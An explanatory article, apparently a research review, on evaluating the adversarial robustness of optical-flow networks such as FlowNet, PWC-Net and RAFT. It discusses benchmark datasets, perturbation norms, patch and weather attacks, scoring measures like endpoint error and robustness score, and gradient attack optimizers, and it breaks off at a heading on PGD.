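# Testing the robustness of optical-flow networks with norm-bounded perturbations and adversarial weather

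## Optical flow, the networks that estimate it, and attacks as tests

Optical flow describes the motion between two video frames by giving each pixel of the first frame a two-dimensional displacement, in pixels, to its matching position in the next. Neural networks now produce the best estimates, and researchers rank them mostly by accuracy on a few public benchmarks. Robustness is a separate property that describes how little the estimate changes when something disturbs the frames. One way to measure it is to attack the network, either with a faint perturbation of the whole image or with rendered snow, rain or fog whose particles an optimizer has arranged to disrupt the estimate.

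Suppose the corner of a number plate is at column 100, row 50 of one frame and at column 106, row 48 of the next. The flow at that pixel is (6, −2). If a network outputs (3, 2), its error is (−3, 4), a vector 5 pixels long. The average endpoint error (AEE), the usual measure of accuracy, is the mean length of these error vectors over all pixels.

Many systems use these displacements. *Spring* (Mehl, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) lists action recognition, driver assistance, robot navigation, medical image registration and video processing as applications. Epidemiologists have also used optical flow to follow the spread of norovirus and influenza across Germany.

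Papers define optical flow slightly differently. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) describes it as the apparent motion of pixels. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the true three-dimensional motion of visible surfaces, projected into the image. The definitions disagree about a moving shadow, which has apparent motion although no surface moves with it. Weather complicates both definitions. A snowflake in front of a wall is a visible surface with its own motion, so a network that estimates the snowflake's motion is not strictly wrong. Whether that estimate is useful depends on the application, since a driver-assistance system should ignore the snowflake but a video editor may want to keep it.

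### Three datasets and their ground truth

Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, the correct displacement at each pixel. As Butler, Wulff and colleagues noted in *A Naturalistic Open Source Movie for Optical Flow Evaluation* (2012), no sensor records it directly, and labelling by hand is impractical and inaccurate. They took it from computer graphics instead. *Sintel* is a short animated film whose makers released all the source files, and Butler and colleagues modified the rendering software, Blender, to also output how far each pixel moves. Some motions exceed 100 pixels per frame. The dataset offers each scene in three versions: flat colours without lighting, a "clean" pass with shading and reflections, and a "final" pass that adds motion blur, defocus and atmospheric effects such as fog. The team had to leave out transparency because a half-transparent pixel has more than one motion,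 so they gave the main character opaque strands of hair.

KITTI 2015 shows real streets, filmed from a car. Menze and Geiger, in *Object Scene Flow for Autonomous Vehicles*, reconstructed the static background from laser scans and the car's own motion, then fitted computer models of vehicles to the moving traffic. They masked out pedestrians and cyclists, whose bodies bend as they move. Lasers also get no return from the sky, so the ground truth has gaps. They found most of the ground truth accurate to about 3 pixels. This matches the tolerance in KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015*, which counts a flow vector as correct if its error is below 3 pixels or below 5% of the true length.

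Spring, from Mehl and colleagues, again uses animated film, but at a higher resolution. They computed the ground truth at twice the image resolution in each direction, which gives four flow vectors per pixel and captures hair and grass thinner than a pixel. They calculated the flow of the sky from the camera's rotation.

| | Sintel | KITTI 2015 | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | animated film | real driving | animated film |
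| Training part | 1,064 frames | 200 scenes | 5,000 stereo frame pairs |
| Test part | 564 frames | 200 scenes | 1,000 stereo frame pairs |
| Frame size | 1024 × 436 | about 0.5 megapixels | 1920 × 1080 |
| Ground truth | every pixel | part of the pixels | every pixel, four vectors each |

All three benchmarks publish the test frames but withhold their ground truth to prevent cheating. This hardly limits robustness tests, because an evaluator can compare a network's output for the unaltered frames (the clean prediction) with its output for the altered frames (the attacked prediction) without ground truth. Schmalfuss and colleagues ran their main comparison this way on the KITTI and Sintel test frames.

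### How the networks match pixels

Classical methods estimated flow by optimization, searching for a smoothly varying field that links points of similar brightness. Networks learn the task from examples, but most still contain an explicit matching step. Convolutional layers first turn the surroundings of each position into a feature vector, a list of numbers. The network then compares vectors from the two frames, usually by their inner product. For example, the vector (1, 0, 2) has an inner product of 5 with (1, 1, 2) and 0 with (0, 3, 0), so (1, 1, 2) is the better match. A cost volume is the table of these scores, with one entry for each pair of a position in the first frame and a candidate position in the second.

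The reliability of the scores depends on the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one feature vector. If the field covers only one picket of a fence, all the other pickets match equally well. A wider field may also include the gatepost, which distinguishes the correct picket from the rest.

*FlowNet* (Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first networks trained to predict flow end to end, FlowNetS and FlowNetC. Both have an encoder, which shrinks the image into coarse features, and a decoder, which expands these back into a flow field. FlowNetS receives the two frames stacked together and has no explicit matching step. FlowNetC processes the frames separately and then correlates their features. To save computation, it compares each position only with candidates up to 20 steps away along each axis of the reduced grid, using every second step, which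 gives 441 scores per position. The later FlowNet2 chains several of these networks together and merges the result with the output of a network specialized for small motions.

SpyNet and PWC-Net work from coarse to fine. They build a pyramid of progressively smaller versions of the input. A motion of 64 pixels shrinks to 2 on a copy 32 times smaller. The network estimates flow at this coarse level, enlarges the estimate, uses it to warp the second frame towards the first, and then estimates only the motion that remains. SpyNet warps the images, while PWC-Net warps feature maps and, as *PRAFlow_RVC* (2020) summarizes, builds a cost volume from them at each level. The design keeps networks small. *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) lists 1.2 million parameters for SpyNet and 8.75 million for PWC-Net, against 162 million for FlowNet2. A known weakness is that a small,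 fast object can vanish at the coarse level, and early mistakes are hard to correct at the finer levels.

Teed and Deng (2020) designed RAFT to avoid this. RAFT computes features at one eighth of the image resolution and compares every position in the first frame with every position in the second. For a Sintel frame, that means roughly 7,000 positions and a cost volume of nearly 50 million scores. RAFT also stores copies of the volume with the scores averaged over blocks of 2, 4 and 8 positions, so that it can still match large motions. It starts from zero flow everywhere and improves the field in steps. At each step, it looks up the scores around the current estimate, and a recurrent unit, a small block that applies the same weights each time, computes a correction.

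GMA keeps this scheme and adds motion information pooled from the whole image, which helps where one object hides another. SEA-RAFT is a later, simplified variant of RAFT, but Oei and colleagues group it with FlowNet2 as a "stacked" network, so family labels vary somewhat between papers.

FlowFormer and GMFlow are transformers, so they rely on attention, which lets the features at one position draw on those at every other. GMFlow applies attention to the features of both frames, then compares every position in one frame with every position in the other and derives the matches directly from that comparison. FlowFormer applies attention to the cost volume.

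### Perturbations, access and norms

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a network's input that an optimizer has chosen in order to spoil the output. The idea comes from image classification. In the original formulation the attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes a classifier C output a wrong label t:

minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t,

with all colour values staying in their valid range. An attack towards a chosen output is targeted. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output.

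Most of these attacks assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights and can compute how each colour value of the input affects the output. An attacker with black-box access does not have the weights, but may, for instance, prepare a perturbation on other networks and hope that it also works on the target.

The double bars in the formula denote a norm, a measure of the perturbation's size. Let colour values run from 0 to 1. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a bound of ε∞ = 0.02 allows about 5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and it grows with the size of the image. Schmalfuss and colleagues correct for this by requiring

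‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ √(2IC),

where I is the number of pixels, C the number of colour channels, and the 2 stands for the two frames. The number ε₂ then limits the root-mean-square change per colour value, whatever the image size.

The same numerical bound allows different perturbations under the L2 and L∞ norms. A pair of Sintel frames contains about 2.7 million colour values. With ε₂ = 0.005, an attack may shift every value by half a percent of the colour range, or turn about 22 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. An L∞ bound of 0.005 allows only the uniform shift. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels and ignores how much each one changes, so it suits attacks that paste a small patch into the picture.

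### Success without a label to flip

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, and the stronger of two attacks is the one that needs the smaller perturbation. Success is harder to recognize against an optical-flow network, which outputs a field of vectors rather than a label. Nearly any change to the frames shifts these vectors a little, and their errors can range from a hundredth of a pixel to a hundred pixels.

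One could still choose a complete flow field as the target and search for the smallest perturbation that produces it. Schmalfuss and colleagues object that this may take a very large perturbation, and that nobody knows in advance whether a given network can output the chosen field at all. The size of the perturbation, by contrast, is entirely under the evaluator's control. They therefore fix the perturbation budget ε and ask how close to the target the attack can get:

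minimize L(f̌, fᵗ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here f̌ is the attacked prediction, fᵗ is the target flow, and L measures the distance between them. Colour values must again stay valid. A common target is zero flow, which is the flow field of a motionless scene. Suppose a network correctly estimates 6 pixels of motion everywhere. If one attack lowers the estimate to 4 pixels and another, within the same budget, lowers it to 1, the second is stronger, although neither reaches the target.

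The choice of target matters more in optical flow than in classification. With ten classes, an evaluator can try all nine wrong labels and keep the most damaging result, which amounts to an untargeted attack. The number of possible flow fields is unlimited, so a result for one target does not rule out a more damaging target.

### From a printed patch to optimized weather

Ranjan and colleagues published the first attack on flow networks in 2019. They optimized a small, colourful disc and pasted it at the same place into both frames. On KITTI 2015, a disc covering about 2% of the image raised FlowNetC's average endpoint error from 14.56 to 82.41 pixels, with errors extending far beyond the disc. SpyNet's error rose only from 20.26 to 21.22 pixels. Ranjan and colleagues suspected that FlowNetC's encoder-decoder design made it vulnerable.

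Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, traced the fault instead to FlowNetC's correlation layer. FlowNetS is also an encoder-decoder but lacks this layer, and it withstood the patch fairly well. They also attacked FlowNetC while replacing the correlation layer's output with values recorded when a harmless noise patch sat in the same spot. The error dropped from 25.95 to 12.67 pixels.

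Schrodi and colleagues attribute FlowNetC's weakness to its small receptive field, which is only 31 pixels wide before the correlation layer, compared with 106 in RAFT and 631 in PWC-Net. The patches contain repeating patterns, so with such a narrow field many positions inside a patch match equally well. A striped black-and-white disc, drawn by hand without optimization, doubled FlowNetC's error at a typical location and quadrupled it at the worst one. Making the network deeper before the correlation layer and improving the training procedure together removed most of the weakness.

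They also found that Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the input colours differently from the data used to train FlowNetC and FlowNet2. After the scaling was corrected, FlowNetC was still vulnerable, but FlowNet2's error under attack fell from 27.59 to 12.40 pixels, close to its normal level. Much of FlowNet2's apparent fragility therefore came from the preprocessing.

Schrodi and colleagues also introduced global attacks on flow, which can change every pixel slightly. With changes of at most 0.02 per colour value, they could steer a network towards almost any flow field, including one that spelled out the number 42. In 2022 Schmalfuss and colleagues designed an attack to maximize damage under an L2 bound. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn then optimized visible particles instead of faint noise, starting with snow in 2022 and extending the method to other weather in 2023.

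### Worst-case test or real threat

These attacks serve two purposes. One is to study a threat, as Ranjan and colleagues did. Their patch had to work at any position and under small rotations and changes of size, because an attacker in the street can't control these exactly. They printed it, placed it in a room and filmed it, and FlowNetC's estimates broke down until a person stepped in front of the patch. They also optimized a black-box version on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net alone, and it raised FlowNetC's error from 14.56 to 86.12 pixels.

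A worst-case test drops such practical constraints. The evaluator has the weights and the exact frames, and may change any colour value within the budget. No realistic attacker has this much access, but the test is meant to find how far a network's output can move when its input barely changes. Computing that maximum exactly is intractable for networks of this kind, but an attack gives a lower bound. If it shifts the flow by 5 pixels, the true worst case is at least 5 pixels. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is, which is why Schmalfuss and colleagues object to using the patch, with all its constraints, as a measure of robustness.

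The same result can therefore be alarming for one purpose and reassuring for the other. Schrodi and colleagues found that global perturbations lost most of their effect when the same pattern had to work on many images, and concluded that flow networks are safe from them as long as attackers cannot reach the image stream. That conclusion is about the threat from attackers, and the worst case for a single frame pair remains as bad as before.

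Adversarial weather looks more natural than a noise pattern, but it too is a test rather than a practical attack, because nobody can place real snowflakes or raindrops according to a network's gradients. The optimizer searches roughly plausible scenes for the one that the network handles worst. This search does not measure how often such a scene would occur by chance.

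## How to score an attack on a flow field

Faint noise and rendered snow leave the evaluator with the same problem. The network has produced a second flow field for the same scene, and the evaluator has to put a number on how bad it is. This takes a distance between flow fields and a choice of which field to compare with. The usual distance is the average endpoint error. For two fields a and b with I pixels each,

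AEE(a, b) = (1/I) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖₂,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the displacements at pixel i. Accuracy benchmarks use the ground truth as one of the two fields, but the formula works for any pair.

### Three fields to compare with

Schmalfuss and colleagues judge an attack by comparing the attacked prediction f̌ with the target fᵗ. They judge a network's robustness by comparing f̌ with the clean prediction f, while other researchers compare f̌ with the ground truth fᵍ.

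| Measure | Formula | A low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Target distance | AEE(f̌, fᵗ) | a strong attack |
| Robustness score | AEE(f̌, f) | a robust network |
| Attacked error | AEE(f̌, fᵍ) | an accurate prediction despite the attack |

Schmalfuss and colleagues call the target distance "attack strength" and the robustness score "adversarial robustness". These names can mislead, because a high attack strength means a weak attack and a high adversarial robustness means a fragile network.

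In this example, one pixel moves 11 pixels to the right, so its true flow is (11, 0). The network's clean prediction is (10, 0), an error of 1 pixel. An attack with a zero-flow target, (0, 0), pushes the prediction to (2, 0). The target distance is then 2, the robustness score is 8, and the attacked error is 9.

The target distance is useful for comparing attacks on one network if the attacks share the same target, norm and budget. The robustness score is useful for comparing networks under one attack.

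The measures constrain each other through the triangle inequality: going straight from one point to another is never longer than going via a third. This holds at every pixel, so it also holds for the average. If the ground truth is the same before and after the attack, it follows that

|attacked error − clean error| ≤ robustness score.

In the example, the clean error is 1 and the robustness score is 8, so the attacked error could be anything from 7 to 9. It is 9 because the attack pushed the prediction directly away from the truth. A low robustness score therefore guarantees that the attack hardly changed the accuracy, but a high score can result from the prediction getting either worse or better.

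### When an attack lowers the error

Suppose a pixel truly moves by (4, 0), but the network predicts (10, 0). A zero-flow attack makes a small change to the frames that halves the prediction to (5, 0). The error against the true motion falls from 6 pixels to 1, so by this measure the network has improved. The robustness score is 5, because it measures how far the attack moved the prediction.

Errors have fallen under attack in real tests too. Schrodi and colleagues pasted their hand-drawn striped disc, 153 pixels wide in this test, at many positions in the KITTI 2015 images and took the median error over the positions. RAFT's error fell from 5.86 to 5.17 pixels, PWC-Net's from 12.55 to 11.42 and SpyNet's from 24.26 to 22.20.

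The scoring probably explains much of this improvement. The disc stays at the same place in both frames, so Schrodi and colleagues set the ground truth underneath it to zero. Several networks estimate this zero motion correctly, whereas the motion of the street that the disc covers is hard to estimate.

Ranjan and colleagues observed a similar but smaller effect with the patch they had optimized on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net. PWC-Net's error fell from 11.03 to 11.01 pixels when they included the patch area in the calculation, but rose to 11.08 when they excluded it. The error of Back2Future, a relative of PWC-Net that learns without ground truth, went from 17.49 to 17.44 with the patch area included and to 17.59 without it. These differences are tiny, but including or excluding about 1% of the image determined whether the attack seemed to help or harm the networks.

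### The case for the clean prediction

Schmalfuss and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the ground truth out of a robustness measure. The first is that a comparison with ground truth measures quality, which may conflict with robustness. If a network has an error of 9 pixels under attack, one cannot tell from that number whether the attack caused the error or the network was already 9 pixels off.

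Their other reason is that altered frames have a different ground truth, which is usually unknown. One can construct it for a patch, as Schrodi and colleagues did with their zero motion, but Schmalfuss and colleagues see no general way to construct it for a perturbation of the whole image.

The strength of this argument depends on the disturbance and on the definition of optical flow. Faint noise does not move any surface in the scene, so if flow is the projected motion of real surfaces, the old ground truth remains correct and an evaluator may use it. If flow is apparent motion, the noise pattern has its own motion, although at half a percent of the colour range this seems a rather technical objection. The argument is much stronger for visible disturbances. Oei and colleagues mention rain, snow and elastic distortion, which warps the image as if it were seen through moving water. All three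 require someone to decide what the correct flow now is.

The robustness score also has a mathematical basis in the Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly a function can amplify a change in its input. For a network F, it is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for all inputs x and y. A small L means that similar frames always produce similar flow. Every attack supplies one pair of inputs, the original and the altered frames, and so gives a lower bound:

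L ≥ ‖f̌ − f‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂.

Two steps connect this bound to the robustness score. The budget limits the denominator to ε₂√(2IC), where C is the number of colour channels. The numerator is at least √I times the AEE, because a root mean square is never smaller than the ordinary mean. The image size then cancels:

L ≥ AEE(f̌, f) / (ε₂√(2C)).

With ε₂ = 0.005, one variant of Schmalfuss and colleagues' attack gave RAFT a robustness score of 25.88 pixels on the KITTI test frames. With three colour channels, this implies that RAFT's Lipschitz constant is at least about 2,100. That figure depends on the units (colour values from 0 to 1, flow in pixels) and means little by itself. But when all networks are attacked with the same budget, their robustness scores rank them in the same order as this lower bound. The attacked error isn't tied to the bound in this way, since it can be large even if the attack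 doesn't change the output.

Oei and colleagues start from the same quotient for disturbances made without an optimizer, such as blur, noise and random weather, but drop the denominator because they had tuned all the disturbances to change the images by a similar amount. They measured that amount with SSIM, an index of visual similarity, rather than with a norm, and allowed noise a much lower similarity (0.2) than the other disturbances (0.7). A robustness score under noise is therefore not strictly comparable with one under blur. Networks can still be compared on the same disturbance, because they all receive the same altered frames.

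### Constant outputs and the case for ground truth

A network that outputs (3, 0) at every pixel of every video is useless, but it has a robustness score of 0 under any attack because its output is perfectly stable. Oei and colleagues regard this result as intended, because stability and accuracy are separate properties. A perfectly accurate network can likewise score badly under a disturbance that changes the motion in the scene, because its output should then change.

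A constant network is easy to spot when the clean error is reported next to the robustness score, but less extreme cases are harder. Halving every vector that a network outputs also halves its robustness score under the same perturbation, although the network is no more robust. Any network that tends to underestimate motion has some of this advantage.

The attacked error avoids the problem, since the constant network would have a large error with or without the attack. Ranjan et al. and Schrodi et al. both scored their patches against ground truth. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) also use ground truth in the attack itself. Their untargeted version of *CosPGD*, an attack designed for networks with an output at every pixel, drives the prediction away from the ground truth.

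None of these papers argues for the choice at length, but there is a reasonable case for it. A driver-assistance system needs correct flow, and a wrong prediction is of little use to it even if the prediction stays the same under attack. The attacked error also distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. For the earlier pixel with true flow (4, 0) and clean prediction (10, 0), attacked predictions of (5, 0) and (15, 0) both give a robustness score of 5, but their errors are 1 and 11. Oei and colleagues themselves call measures based on ground truth equally valid.

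Attack scores are harder to compare between networks of different accuracy. Schrodi and colleagues placed optimized patches, 102 pixels wide, at the most damaging position in each KITTI image. The last two columns below are calculated from the errors they reported.

| | Clean error | Attacked error | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 2.62 | 45% |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 5.53 | 44% |
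| SpyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 | 3.21 | 13% |

SpyNet has the highest error of the three under attack, but its error was nearly as high without the patch. PWC-Net has the largest increase in pixels. RAFT has the largest relative increase, by a narrow margin, because dividing by its small clean error magnifies any change. Ranjan and colleagues reported this relative increase alongside the errors, and it puts accurate networks at a disadvantage.

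Ground truth is also scarce. An attack could ruin the flow where KITTI has no ground truth without raising the attacked error. Agnihotri and colleagues list the lack of ground truth for test sets as a limitation of untargeted attacks such as theirs. Ranjan and colleagues had already dealt with this problem by training their patches on the network's clean predictions in place of ground truth. This gave them about 32,000 training frames instead of 200, and they used the real ground truth only for the final evaluation.

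The robustness score is the better choice for a worst-case test with faint noise, because such a test measures how far the output can move. The attacked error matters more when assessing a threat to a working system, provided the correct flow is known. When ground truth exists, an evaluator can report both measures along with the clean error.

### Choosing the target flow

A targeted attack also needs a target flow field. Zero flow is the same target for every scene and network, so it is convenient when one perturbation has to work on many frame pairs. It is also easy to interpret, since a successful attack makes the network predict no motion.

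The negative-flow target, fᵗ = −f, reverses every vector of the clean prediction. It goes back to Ranjan and colleagues, who optimized their patch to reverse the predicted vectors. The target depends on the network, so at the same pixel a network that predicts (10, 0) gets a target of (−10, 0), and one that predicts (4, 0) gets (−4, 0). Where the clean flow is zero, the target is also zero and requires no change to the prediction.

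Schmalfuss and colleagues tried both targets on RAFT with the KITTI test frames and ε₂ = 0.005. RAFT's clean flow on these frames has a mean length of 32.37 pixels, which is the distance to zero flow that remained after one variant of the attack failed to change the flow at all. The clean prediction is therefore 32.37 pixels from the zero-flow target and twice as far, 64.74 pixels, from the negative-flow target. The strongest version of the attack ended 3.54 pixels from zero flow and 18.84 pixels from negative flow.

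The negative-flow attack looks much less successful than the zero-flow attack when scored by target distance, but it moved the prediction further. By the triangle inequality, its robustness score is at least 64.74 − 18.84 = 45.9 pixels, while the zero-flow attack's score is at most 32.37 + 3.54 = 35.9 pixels. A zero-flow attack can therefore come close to its target and still move the prediction much less than the worst-case attack would.

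An attack can also target an arbitrary flow field. Schrodi and colleagues made networks output the flow of a different KITTI scene, and Schmalfuss and colleagues pushed predictions on KITTI frames close to a flow field from Sintel, though with a budget of ε₂ = 0.1, twenty times the one they used for ranking networks. An arbitrary field is less suitable for ranking because it may lie close to one network's clean prediction and far from another's, so the outcome may depend on which field the evaluator picked.

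An untargeted attack maximizes a distance, for instance between the predicted flow and the ground truth, instead of moving the prediction toward a target. It doesn't have to stop at any particular flow field, but the evaluator can't use the distance to a target to check whether the optimization worked.

### The ceiling of a zero-flow attack

The zero-flow target has a further consequence for the robustness score. Let m be the mean length of the clean flow, d the target distance and r the robustness score:

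m = AEE(f, 0), d = AEE(f̌, 0), r = AEE(f̌, f).

The triangle inequality gives

|m − d| ≤ r ≤ m + d.

If the attack reaches its target, d is 0 and both limits equal m, so the robustness score is exactly the mean length of the clean flow, however fragile the network is. Once a network outputs zero everywhere, a stronger attack or a larger budget cannot raise the score.

This ceiling applies to attacks that succeed. An attack that overshoots can exceed it. If the clean prediction is (10, 0) and the attacked prediction is (−5, 0), the score is 15 although m is 10. A score far above m is therefore a sign that the attack missed its target.

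Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT with a zero-flow target, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. They recorded both distances at increasing numbers of optimization steps. The sums in the table are calculated from their figures, and all values are in pixels.

| Steps | KITTI: target distance | KITTI: robustness score | Sum | Sintel final: target distance | Sintel final: robustness score | Sum |
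|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6 | 11.2 | 31.8 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 17.7 | 32.0 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 23.4 | 32.4 | 2.6 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 25.8 | 32.3 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| 40 | 4.8 | 27.4 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 12.3 | 13.6 |

As the attack gets stronger, the target distance falls and the robustness score rises by nearly the same amount. The sum of the two can never be smaller than m, and it equals m when every attacked vector lies on the line between the clean vector and zero. The nearly constant sum suggests that the attack mostly shortens the vectors without turning them.

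After 40 steps, RAFT's score is 27.4 on KITTI but only 12.3 on Sintel. The attack removes nearly all of the motion RAFT predicts on both datasets, and the score is lower on Sintel because there is less motion to remove. The mean clean flow can be at most 31.8 pixels on KITTI and 13.6 on Sintel, the smallest sums in the table, so the score has reached at least 86% of its ceiling on KITTI and at least 90% on Sintel. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that RAFT is more than twice as robust on Sintel.

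The ceiling also differs between networks on the same frames. When Agnihotri and colleagues compared their attack with that of Schmalfuss and colleagues on KITTI, the two distances added up to about 14.3 pixels for SpyNet, 22.4 for PWC-Net and 32.8 for RAFT. SpyNet's clean flow therefore has a mean length of at most 14.3 pixels, less than half of RAFT's. Its large clean error is consistent with this, since a network that misses fast motion predicts short vectors. If an attack erased the flow of both networks completely, SpyNet's robustness score would be less than half of RAFT's, so SpyNet would look far more robust.

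Large perturbation budgets make robustness scores harder to compare across networks. Schmalfuss and colleagues found that the score stopped rising much once the budget ε₂ reached about 0.01, because the attack had already removed most of the predicted motion. Beyond that point, ranking networks by robustness score largely ranks them by how much motion they predict before the attack.

One remedy is to divide the attacked flow's mean distance from zero by the mean clean length, which gives the share of motion that survives. At ε₂ = 0.005, a version of the attack that Schmalfuss and colleagues ran on all networks left SpyNet 4.54 pixels from zero flow and RAFT 3.76 pixels. SpyNet kept roughly a third of its clean motion and RAFT about an eighth, so the low ceiling accounts for only part of SpyNet's advantage. The calculation is rough because SpyNet's mean clean length comes from Agnihotri and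 colleagues' experiments, not the same run.

### Means and outlier rates

An average doesn't show how the change is spread over the image. A mean of 3 pixels may come from a uniform shift of 3 pixels, or from a shift of 60 pixels in 5% of the image. Outlier rates measure the share of pixels affected. The 1px rate is the share of pixels whose endpoint error exceeds 1 pixel. KITTI's rate, Fl, is the share whose error exceeds 3 pixels or 5% of the true length, whichever is larger. An error of 4 pixels is therefore an outlier on a vector of length 20, where the tolerance is 3 pixels, but not on a vector of length 100, where it is 5.

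These rates were designed to measure accuracy, but they can also measure robustness if the evaluator replaces the ground truth with the clean prediction. Oei and colleagues report the mean and both rates this way.

Imagine two networks, A and B, under the same attack. In A, 5% of the vectors change by 60 pixels and the rest stay as they were. In B, every vector changes by 2 pixels. If no vector is extremely long, the results are:

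| | Mean change | 1px rate | Fl rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3 pixels | 5% | 5% |
| Network B | 2 pixels | 100% | 0% |

B is more robust by the mean and by Fl, while A is far more robust by the 1px rate. Which result matters depends on the use. A video editor who warps one frame onto another may notice a 2-pixel shift across the whole frame, whereas a robot avoiding obstacles is probably in more danger from a 60-pixel error in a small region.

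Oei and colleagues' measurements contain disagreements of this size. Under rendered rain, FlowNet2's flow changes by 63.71 pixels on average and GMFlow's by only 8.60, but the share of pixels whose flow changes by more than 1 pixel is 48% for FlowNet2 and 64% for GMFlow. These figures imply that rain affects a smaller share of FlowNet2's vectors but changes them far more, by about 130 pixels on average compared with about 13 for GMFlow.

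The mean change and the 1px rate also rank networks differently when averaged over all 20 disturbances in the benchmark by Oei and colleagues. Among nine networks, GMFlow ranks second by the mean (2.98 pixels) but last by the 1px rate (40.89%). FlowNet2 ranks eighth by the mean (7.01 pixels) but second by the 1px rate (18.84%). Rain and snow alone contribute about three quarters of FlowNet2's mean. GMFlow's changes are smaller but more widespread. When the images were reduced to coarse blocks, 68% of its vectors changed by more than 1 pixel, but the mean change was 1.96 pixels.

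Under a zero-flow attack, the mean also gives most of the weight to fast regions. Suppose a tenth of the image moves by 100 pixels and the rest by 1 pixel. The mean clean length is then 10.9 pixels. An attack that erases only the flow in the fast tenth scores 10, which is 92% of the ceiling, while the 1px rate is only 10%. Outlier rates also have ceilings. After a complete zero-flow attack, the 1px rate equals the share of pixels whose clean flow was longer than 1 pixel.

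Agnihotri and colleagues compared CosPGD with PGD, a standard attack from image classification, in untargeted attacks on RAFT. The mean errors were very similar, but PGD changed a few pixels drastically while CosPGD changed many moderately. For their zero-flow attacks, they therefore also plotted how many pixels end up within any given distance of the target, which avoids having to choose a threshold. CosPGD brought more pixels close to zero flow than PGD did and left fewer far from it.

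## Optimizing a norm-bounded perturbation for one frame pair

To attack a frame pair, an optimizer adjusts every colour value in both frames, so the result depends on the optimizer as well as the network. An optimizer that stops early or moves in a poor direction produces a weak attack and a misleadingly low robustness score. The simplest choices, I-FGSM and PGD, come from image classification. CosPGD modifies PGD, while the Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) by Schmalfuss and colleagues is specific to optical flow. Large benchmarks have since included adversarial attacks. For instance, Agnihotri and colleagues' *FlowBench* applies nine to 57 sets of trained network weights.

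### The constrained problem

Let x₁ and x₂ be the two frames, with colour values from 0 to 1, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes added to them. A targeted attack has to solve

minimize L(f̌, fᵗ) over δ₁ and δ₂,

subject to ‖(δ₁, δ₂)‖ ≤ ε, 0 ≤ x₁ + δ₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ + δ₂ ≤ 1.

As before, f̌ is the attacked prediction, fᵗ is the target flow, and L is the loss, the distance between them. The budget ε limits the total perturbation across both frames. The colour range applies to each value separately, so a value of 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01, however much budget is left.

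With frames of 1242 × 375 pixels, which Schmalfuss and colleagues give as typical for KITTI, the problem is large. Each frame has 465,750 pixels, so two colour frames contain 2 × 3 × 465,750 = 2,794,500 values. Under the L2 bound ε₂√(2IC), a budget of ε₂ = 0.005 allows a total norm of

0.005 × √2,794,500 ≈ 8.4.

The root-mean-square change is 0.005 × 255, or about 1.3 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

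The space is too large to search by trial and error, so all four methods use the gradient. Each method runs the network on the current frames, calculates the loss, and works backwards through the layers to find how a slight increase in each colour value would change the loss. One backward pass gives all 2.8 million derivatives. The methods differ in how they turn the derivatives into a step and how they stay within the constraints.

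### I-FGSM and its fixed number of steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, and I-FGSM is its iterative version. I-FGSM divides the budget ε∞ into J equal parts and repeats the update

δ ← δ − (ε∞/J) · sgn(∇L)

The method updates the frames J times, starting from the unaltered frames. Each step uses only the sign of each derivative, not its size. The method lowers a colour value by ε∞/J if raising it would increase the loss, and raises it by the same amount if that would reduce the loss. With ε∞ = 0.02 and ten steps, each step changes every value by 0.002, about half a level on a 0–255 scale.

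Using only the sign of the gradient makes sense under an L∞ bound, which limits each value separately, so even a value with little influence on the loss can move the full distance without restricting the others. An L2 bound limits the combined size of the changes, so a sign step uses too much of that limit on values that barely affect the loss. For example, suppose two colour values have derivatives 3 and 0.01. Moving each value by 0.002 against the sign of its derivative lowers the loss by about 0.0060. A step of the same L2 length against the gradient puts nearly all the change into the first value and lowers the loss by about 0.0085.

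I-FGSM can't exceed the bound ε∞, because it takes J steps of size ε∞/J. A value in the perturbation reaches the bound only if its derivative keeps the same sign throughout. With a bound of 0.02 and ten steps, a value that moves in the opposite direction in three of them ends at 0.008. Schmalfuss and colleagues object that the method stops just when the perturbation gets close to the bound, where further steps could still rearrange it to do more damage.

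I-FGSM was nevertheless strong enough for Schrodi and colleagues' targeted attacks, which used ε∞ = 0.02 and steps of 0.002. They ran 100 steps for the flow field that spelled out the number 42. Those steps would add up to 0.2, ten times the bound, so the procedure must have cut the perturbation back along the way. In that respect it was closer to PGD than to the version of I-FGSM that Schmalfuss and colleagues criticize.

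Schrodi and colleagues also attacked PWC-Net, RAFT and their deepened FlowNetC on ten randomly chosen KITTI pairs, reduced to 640 × 256 pixels, with bounds from 0.002 to 0.02. The attacked flow was closer to the target than to the true flow, and it moved closer to the target as the bound increased. Ten pairs are enough to show that an attack can steer the flow toward a target, but too few to measure how reliably it does so or to rank the networks.

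### PGD: stepping past the bound and returning

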